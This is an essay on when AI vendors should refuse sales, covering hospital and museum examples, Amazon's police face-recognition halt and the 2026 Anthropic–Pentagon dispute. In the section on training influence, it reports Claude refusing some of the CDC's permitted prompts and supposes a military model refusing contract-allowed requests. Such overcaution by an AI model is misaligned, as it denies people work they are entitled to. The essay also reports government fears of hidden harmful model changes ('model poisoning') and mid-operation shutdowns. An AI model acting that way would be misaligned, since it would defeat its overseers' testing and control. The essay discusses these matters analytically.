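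The British government reached a similar view of the risk but acted differently. In September 2024 it suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (2025) explains, the government had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law there. But it exempted F-35 parts going to a spares pool shared by all the countries with the jet. Ministers argued that withdrawing from the programme would have a "profound and immediate impact" on national security, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*.

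Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. The High Court accepted that Israel could use the parts to break humanitarian law but held that the decision belonged to the government. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025), partly because the minister had not claimed to be applying the export criteria when he made the exemption. Another obstacle, according to the campaign group CAAT's *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences*, is that Parliament has not made the Arms Trade Treaty part of domestic law. Dutch export law, by contrast, incorporates the state's treaty obligations.

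The Dutch rule is the better model for a vendor estimating risk, because it stops the value of a contract from influencing the estimate. If the vendor's directors decide to sell despite a clear risk, they should record that they are overriding the assessment and why, as British ministers did. They should not lower the estimate to make the sale look safe. The vendor should also set a date for the next review, since a hospital's staffing can change quickly.

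### A refusal test

The vendor should first consider how bad the harm could be and who would suffer it. If a mistake is minor and easy to correct, or would hurt only people who understood and accepted the risk, the vendor can describe the failures it knows about and leave the decision to the buyer. Many small harms can add up to a serious one, so the vendor should also consider how many people a mistake would affect.

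If the harm would be severe or irreversible and would fall on people who never agreed to it, the vendor should compare the error rate that would remain after realistic review with the rate it set as tolerable. It should make this comparison twice, once assuming the buyer keeps its promise and once assuming the buyer breaks it.

| Errors if the buyer keeps its promise | Errors if it does not | Decision |
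|---|---|---|
| Tolerable | Tolerable | Sell |
| Tolerable | Too many | Sell only if the vendor can verify the promise |
| Too many | Too many | Refuse, or agree a narrower use |

A buyer's assurance affects the decision only in the middle row, and only if the vendor can check it. In the last row, the sale is unacceptable even if the buyer keeps its word. The table leaves out offers to pay for damage because they do not prevent errors.

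A vendor should refuse to negotiate over some uses, however reliable its system is. One example is the life insurer's plan to search old X-rays for reasons to reject applicants. The vendor can keep a list of such uses, like the one in Article 6.

### Applying the test to a hospital and a museum

The hospital group with 2,000 serious findings a year needs the full test, because a missed tumour can be fatal and the patients haven't agreed to the risk. Suppose the vendor and the hospital decide that missing 30 findings a year, or 1.5%, would be tolerable. Review would cut the model's 100 misses to 20 if the hospital kept its promise, but only to 60 if the radiologists caught 40% of them.

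This puts the hospital in the middle row, and so far the vendor has only a letter and a staffing plan with a quarter of the hours needed. It should refuse the sale for now. Either of two results would reverse that decision:

- **The radiologists catch at least 80 of 100 planted errors.** Their true catch rate would then probably lie between 71% and 87%, which leaves between 13 and 29 wrong reports a year. Catching 40 of 50 would not be enough, because the range would then reach 34. The hospital would also have to fund the hours that the radiologists needed in the trial.
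- **A new version of the model flags 200 serious findings in a row without a miss.** By the rule of three, its miss rate would probably be no higher than 1.5%. The sale would then no longer depend on the review, provided the test scans resembled the hospital's own.

The vendor can also reverse its decision after the sale. If, a year after delivery, the radiologists catch only 60 of 100 planted errors, about 40 patients a year are leaving with a wrong report, and the vendor should restrict the model's role.

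In the meantime the vendor could offer the model for a narrower use, sorting the queue so that radiologists see suspicious scans first. The radiologists would still read every scan, without seeing a draft. If the model missed a tumour, that scan would wait longer, so the hospital would need to limit how long any scan can wait.

Suppose a local museum wants an image model to write captions for 50,000 old postcards. The model names the wrong place in 5% of the captions, and the museum promises that volunteers will check every one. If they catch half of the mistakes, 1,250 wrong captions will appear on the museum's website. The vendor has no way to check how careful the volunteers are, and probably doesn't need to. A visitor might look for a bridge in the wrong town, and anyone who notices the mistake can email the museum. The vendor should tell the museum about the 5% error rate and make the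 sale.

A change of use could reverse that answer too. Suppose the museum's collection turns out to include police photographs from the 1990s, and the museum wants the model to name the people in them. A wrong name could label a living person a criminal, and search engines might copy the caption before anyone corrected it. The vendor should exclude those photographs until it has evidence about the model's mistakes on faces and about the volunteers' checks.

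### Objections to refusing

Buyers often know their own setting better than the vendor does. A hospital's managers know their patients, backlog and staff, and New York's courts let an experienced buyer decline a safety feature partly for that reason. But the managers don't know how the model fails unless the vendor tells them, and patients go untreated if the managers are wrong. The vendor can treat the managers' knowledge as evidence. If they say their radiologists are unusually careful, a trial with planted errors can check that claim. A vendor applying the test for refusing a sale would change its mind after a good result.

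Whether refusing a sale reduces harm depends on how likely the buyer is to get a worse model from a rival. Suppose a vendor's model would cause 40 extra missed findings a year at a hospital with weak review, and a rival's model would cause 60. If the vendor refuses and there is a 50% chance that the hospital buys from the rival, the expected number of extra missed findings is 30, so refusing is better. If the chance is 80%, the expected number is 48, so refusing is worse. The break-even chance is 40/60, or about 67%.

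The objection can therefore be correct, but it depends on how likely a rival is to make the sale instead, and the vendor has a financial reason to exaggerate that likelihood. The vendor should ask whether a rival has a certified product and whether the hospital is already talking to that rival. The same reasoning can also lead two vendors to sell only because each expects the other to, giving the hospital an unready model that neither would otherwise have supplied. Even when a rival is nearly certain to make the sale, the argument supports selling on the strictest conditions the hospital will accept, rather than relying on a letter.

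The F-35 cases show how much the ease of replacing a supplier can vary. In March 2024, a month after the Hague ruling, Joop's *Rutte zoekt naar geitenpaadjes om door te gaan met verboden wapenleveringen* (2024) relayed a report by the broadcaster NOS that the Dutch defence ministry wanted diplomats to look for ways to supply the parts from other countries. The exclusion also does not affect Dutch exports to other countries in the programme, and the campaign group PAX's *Crucial victory* claims only that no parts have gone "directly" to Israel. The Dutch refusal may therefore have had little effect on Israel's jets. British ministers, by contrast, argued that withdrawing British parts would disrupt the whole programme. Refusing has the most effect when a supplier is hard to replace, but that is also when it has the greatest drawbacks.

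In a 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a chemist named George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams argued that George's convictions and his own part in the work matter, and that deciding he should take the job on consequences alone leaves them out. A vendor could make the same argument about the uses on its list of absolute refusals. The argument is less persuasive for a missed tumour, because the patient cares whether the tumour is found, not whose software missed it.

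**Refusal denies people the benefits.** This objection is strongest when patients would get poor care without the model. Suppose a rural hospital's scans wait three months to be read, and 300 of the 2,000 patients with serious findings get much worse during the wait. A model that misses 60 of those findings but ends the wait would help far more people than it harmed. A vendor that refused to sell it because it allowed at most 30 misses would be putting its reputation ahead of those patients. The miss rate a vendor tolerates should therefore depend on what would happen to patients without the sale.

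The vendor should check that alternative as carefully as any other claim by the buyer. The hospital might have other ways to end the wait, such as paying an outside reading company, or it might have created the shortage by cutting radiologist jobs to pay for the model.

A vendor that refuses may also lose more than one contract. The Dutch state secretary, de Vries, told parliament that other countries might see the Netherlands as a less reliable partner. A small company with one large customer may struggle to absorb that loss, and its directors will be tempted to judge the risk of selling acceptable.

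**Vendors may cite reliability when their real reason for refusing a sale is commercial or moral.** Suppose the scan vendor also sells a more expensive service in which its own radiologists read scans remotely. It could tell the hospital that the software is unready so that the hospital buys the service instead. American companies can generally choose their customers, within the limits of competition and discrimination law, so the hospital probably could not force a sale.

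It could ask the vendor for reasons that an outsider can check. An honest vendor that refuses over reliability names the failure, gives the measured rate and says what result would change its answer. If the vendor has sold the same version to a hospital whose radiologists catch fewer errors, reliability is probably not its reason for refusing this one. A vendor that objects on moral grounds should give that as its reason.

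### Amazon's halt on police face recognition

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, and compared them with 25,000 arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members. The ACLU had used the default setting, which reported any match with a confidence score of at least 80%. Amazon replied that it advised police to use 99%. Customers could ignore this advice, and the next year Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Rekognition's few known police customers, did not set a threshold.

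On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced that it would stop police from using its face recognition for a year. It still let organisations that search for missing and trafficked children use the service. IBM and Microsoft announced their own restrictions the same week. In May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice.

Much of the refusal test supports that decision. A wrongful arrest is a severe harm, the person arrested has not agreed to the risk, and Amazon had little assurance that officers were following its advice. But Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules on the ethical use of face recognition, and did not give reliability as its reason. It did not say what error rate or form of police review it would accept, so a department that wanted to use the service could not show that it was ready.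 Critics could reasonably suspect that the timing had more to do with public pressure than with the software.

Congress passed no such law during the year. Boston banned its own officials from using face recognition later that June, and Virginia and Maine restricted police use in 2021. The protests probably influenced these restrictions more than Amazon did, though nobody can separate their effects.

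Other companies kept supplying the police. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos copied from the internet, said in 2020 that it would stay in the market. In March 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that it had run nearly a million searches for American police. In November 2022, after a Clearview match, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, and he spent most of a week in jail.

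This is weaker evidence for the replacement objection than it seems. Amazon had so few known police customers that its departure could not have changed the market much, and Clearview was already selling to hundreds of agencies before the halt. Washington County paid Amazon only about $6 to $12 a month, and at that price Rekognition might have spread to many small departments that could not afford a specialist system. The halt may therefore have prevented some arrests, though nobody can count them.

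Amazon's halt was also narrower than it sounded. In January 2024 reporters noticed that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition to search images and video. Amazon denied relaxing its policy, which it said covered police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had contracted to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office that would include face matching for police. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitment, which ruled out general-purpose face recognition and mass surveillance. A vendor can avoid such disputes by announcing a refusal together with a list of the functions, customers and purposes it covers.

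## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which had promised to use the models only lawfully, responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and excluding its products. Two federal courts have since reviewed that label under different statutes and reached opposite results.

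### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used versions called Claude Gov through other contractors' platforms. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

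Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found no sign that the department had regarded either restriction as a security risk before the dispute.

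In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted to replace every restriction with permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

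Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording throughout the winter. During that time, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude, but Michael later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust the company.

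Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated it as essential to national security.

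Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted an order forbidding any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its opening brief to the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had made separate designations under two statutes, and that a different court reviews each. On the morning the notice arrived, Michael emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

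### How much of the refusal was about reliability

Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not ready for use in autonomous weapons. Its usage policy described the prohibited uses as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic based the proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, not on a judgment of how the department runs its operations. In his public statement of 26 February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. Anthropic probably would not have made that offer if it objected to such weapons in all circumstances.

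Anthropic's objection to surveillance is harder to classify. Amodei argued that AI makes possible surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". An agency can lawfully buy personal data from brokers, for example, and a model could assemble it into profiles of millions of people's movements, contacts and opinions. Better performance would make that worse, so this is an objection to the use itself. But Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a concern about reliability. In the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* of March, Lin summarised the company's position as being that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role.

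Anthropic also objected to autonomous weapons partly on principle. In a January essay, Amodei wrote about them alongside surveillance and called for "bright red lines" against what he called AI-enabled totalitarianism. Anthropic told the court that giving up the restrictions would contradict its "deeply held values".

This mixture weakened Anthropic's negotiating position. Lin's order mentions Anthropic's training and testing but gives no failure rate for target selection and no result that would have persuaded the company to lift the restriction. The department could therefore suspect that no test result would satisfy Anthropic. Anthropic may have had reasons to keep such figures out of a public court file, and "lethal autonomous warfare" covers too many kinds of weapon for a single number. The company could still have proposed a test for one of them, such as a system that shoots down incoming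 drones over the open sea.

### What "any lawful use" promises

The Pentagon's main assurance was that it would obey the law. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

A promise to use weapons lawfully protects against some of the danger they pose. The law of war forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so fielding a weapon known to be unable to tell them apart would be unlawful. But the law does not set an acceptable error rate, and an honest mistake after reasonable precautions is generally not a violation. If an autonomous drone assessed 1,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign and wrongly attacked 1% of them, it would hit ten, and the department might still have kept its promise in each case.

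On surveillance, the promise rules out only what the law already prohibits, and Anthropic objected that the law permits too much. The two sides could have agreed completely on what the department intended and still disagreed about the clause.

The department argued that ruling out these uses in writing, even if it did not want them, would give a supplier a say over military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael wrote in his memorandum justifying the designation that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

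Lin found no evidence of such a demand apart from the usage restrictions. In a later declaration, Michael traced the phrase to a meeting on 4 December where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions. An official imagining a missile attack would have understood it as having to call a company in San Francisco for permission to shoot back. A fixed list of exceptions, agreed in advance, would have been a better offer because it would have removed the need to call.

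### Directive 3000.09 and other vendors' agreements

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target.

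The directive adds two checks relevant to a vendor's worries about readiness. The department must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also review most lethal autonomous systems before development and again before the military fields them, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. People who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war. These checks go well beyond the hospital's letter because they require evidence and name the officials who must give approval. But the department runs the checks itself, can change the directive, and need not show a vendor the results.

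OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department hours after the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. The extracts OpenAI published permit use for all lawful purposes. Under these terms, the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The extracts also cite the testing rules in Directive 3000.09.

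OpenAI's clause prohibits lethal autonomous warfare only where another rule already requires human control, whereas Anthropic's prohibited it outright. OpenAI said the contract held the department to the rules in force at signing. The published extract gives the directive's date, but its sentence on human control refers only to department policy, so a later, looser policy could lead to a dispute over what the clause means.

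OpenAI put more weight on how it would deliver its models. It said they would run only in the cloud, not on weapons, with its own safety software in place and security-cleared employees involved. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and he does not test the claim in the leaked passages that Lin quotes. Running models only in the cloud keeps them from controlling a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone.

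In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added wording that said the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department could therefore accept a written limit on surveillance, at least one that followed existing law. Because of the word "intentionally", the limit does not cover the accidental over-collection that Anthropic had warned about.

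Other vendors accepted similar terms. Axios reported in February that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to allow all lawful uses on classified systems. In April, The Information reported that Google had agreed to allow any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that Google's models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no right to veto lawful operations. The lack of a veto directly addresses the Pentagon's complaint, and it makes the limits on surveillance and weapons closer to advice.

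### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic gave evidence in the Northern District of California that it could do neither, and no one rebutted it. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the department or a main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot read the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything.

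The two restrictions were therefore purely contractual. If an officer had used Claude to pick targets without supervision, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor, a journalist or a lawsuit. It could then have complained, sued or declined to supply the next version. Hegseth's fear of a veto was exaggerated in this respect, because Anthropic could not have stopped an operation. Anthropic's position was also weaker than it sounded, because it relied on a buyer's promise that the company could not check.

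That reliance might still have been reasonable. A written prohibition gives military lawyers a reason to object before a project starts, and contractors such as Palantir have their own contracts to protect. Government agencies also leave records that inspectors general and congressional committees can demand. These checks make a promise more reliable than one nobody would examine, though nobody has measured by how much.

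Training gives Anthropic another kind of influence. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked to fix the problem. A future military model might similarly refuse requests, even requests that its contract allowed.

The government's case moved in this direction during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were warning of "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a new version. Lin answered that the department and outside cloud companies test every new version before the department approves it, and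 noted that the government did not claim its own audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any wrongdoing. Testing is a good defence against crude changes but a weaker one against behaviour that appears only in rare situations. However, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, including the ones it was buying instead.

### Two statutes and two rulings

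On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Henderson dissented.

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 Act |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
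| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, since the law targets covert, hostile acts | No |
| Notice to Anthropic | Had to come before the designation | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

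Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, and that openly insisting on a contract term is neither. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it. The statute requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his six identical letters. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

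Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252 but held that the 2018 Act is broader. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. The majority thought this could count as manipulating the product even if the company meant well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The department could keep using an old version it had already tested, but not for long, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

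The judges had shown this interest by April, when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had itself refused the disputed uses largely because Claude is unpredictable.

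Henderson thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the 2018 Act too broadly. Because the Act lists it alongside sabotage and maliciously introducing an unwanted function, she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct, not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

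Her warning exposes a real difficulty in the majority's reading. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on that reading almost any of them could pose the risk whenever it disagreed with the department about use. In the majority's favour, the statute uses "any person" where the older law uses "adversary", so Congress evidently meant to cover more people. It is less clear whether Congress also meant to cover harmless motives, because "maliciously" is still in the list. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

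The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the difference in statutes explains less of this disagreement. Lin relied on the public attacks of 27 February, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and on Michael's complaint that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The courts differed perhaps partly because they were reviewing different acts. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by every military contractor, which are hard to explain as a response to one contract term. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion confined to the department's own supply chain, and a buyer that cannot get the terms it wants would ordinarily stop buying. Even so, both designations rested on Michael's memorandum, which includes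 his complaint about the press.

Events after the designation make the alleged danger harder to believe. In April, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was releasing for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in Lin's record, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the decision conflicts with Lin's, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless because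 Anthropic received the department's materials on 19 March, replied, and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

The conflict with Lin's ruling may carry little weight, because the majority already distinguished the two statutes and a California trial judge's ruling does not bind appeal judges in Washington. The petition's argument about contractors in general is better suited to a full court, which normally rehears only cases that are exceptionally important or conflict with earlier decisions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

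### Who would pay for a mistaken attack

Neither court decided who would be liable if Claude failed. The judges ruled on procurement, free speech and fair procedure, and none of the parties had been hurt by the software.

Suppose Anthropic had signed on 27 February, and an autonomous drone running Claude later destroyed an ambulance abroad. The victims would struggle to sue the United States, which has kept its immunity for wartime combat and for injuries in foreign countries. They might sue Anthropic instead. The company could try the *Boyle* defence for military contractors, but "any lawful use" is too vague to meet the defence's first condition.

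Amodei's emails would then prove that Anthropic had considered Claude unfit for this use a few weeks before agreeing to it, which would be very damaging evidence in a negligence case. They would also help Anthropic meet the condition in *Boyle* about warning the government. A vendor that had never raised the problem would leave less evidence against itself, but if it had known about the danger, it would find that condition harder to meet.

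The department's promise to act lawfully would not help the victims or the company, because it contains no offer to pay, and most officials could not make an open-ended one. If Anthropic's refusal had held, the company would at least have had a contract showing that it had prohibited the way the department used Claude. The contract would help Anthropic argue that it should not have been expected to foresee that use, though less so if it had known the department was ignoring the restriction.

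### Should a supplier be able to limit military uses?

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts enforce them, whereas nobody elected Anthropic. A company's limits could also reflect values that most citizens reject. A vendor that believed the United States should not defend Taiwan, for example, could prohibit its model from helping. Few people who admired Anthropic's stand would want that vendor's view to prevail, and it is difficult to write a rule that protects Anthropic's limits but not that vendor's.

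There is also a practical argument against letting vendors set their own limits on military use. If five vendors each defined "mass surveillance" differently, an analyst using all five would need a lawyer to answer an ordinary question, and commanders cannot plan around a tool that might become unavailable when a supplier reads its contract differently. Thayer (2026) makes the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, where he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vendor of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

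Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, a company that declines to sell something it expects to fail leaves the government free to decide everything except what that company will make. The government can hire a rival, build its own system or ask Congress for a law. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors, so Anthropic's refusal could not have left the military without AI.

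Both positions allow a vendor to walk away, so they are closer than the public quarrel suggested. They differ on whether a vendor may sell its product and keep conditions on its use. An aircraft maker also sets limits, such as a maximum speed, but an air force can exceed them in an emergency without the maker's permission, accepting the risk with full information. The Pentagon could fairly ask for the same arrangement with Anthropic, in which the company warns in writing that Claude is unfit for autonomous weapons and the department then decides for itself whether to use it for them.

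That would be a good answer if the risk fell only on the department's pilots, but the people most likely to die from a targeting error have not agreed to bear it. Relying on an expert buyer is also easiest to justify when someone judges each case independently, and a fully autonomous weapon removes that person by design. Under the refusal test for severe harm to strangers, Anthropic had good grounds to withhold Claude from this use until it saw convincing tests. The department had engineers and a directive that requires such tests. A contract could have allowed Claude's use in a particular weapon once the weapon had passed them, and let Anthropic staff with security clearances read the results.

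No test would have settled the surveillance dispute, and each side has a better argument than its opponents usually admit. Legislators should decide how far a state may watch its own citizens, which favours the Pentagon. But officials are poorly placed to judge limits on their own power over voters, and a legislature that has not yet considered what AI makes possible has not really approved it. A private company's refusal is a weak substitute for a statute because it binds only that company and stops working as soon as the company changes its mind or a competitor signs.

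The argument for letting elected officials decide does not justify punishing a company for refusing. Trade associations told the federal court for the Northern District of California that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such punishment would discourage professional debate. A military buyer needs to hear about failures from the people who built the system. If a vendor can lose billions of dollars in revenue for refusing a use it considers unsafe, the next vendor has a strong reason to withhold its test results and sign the contract.
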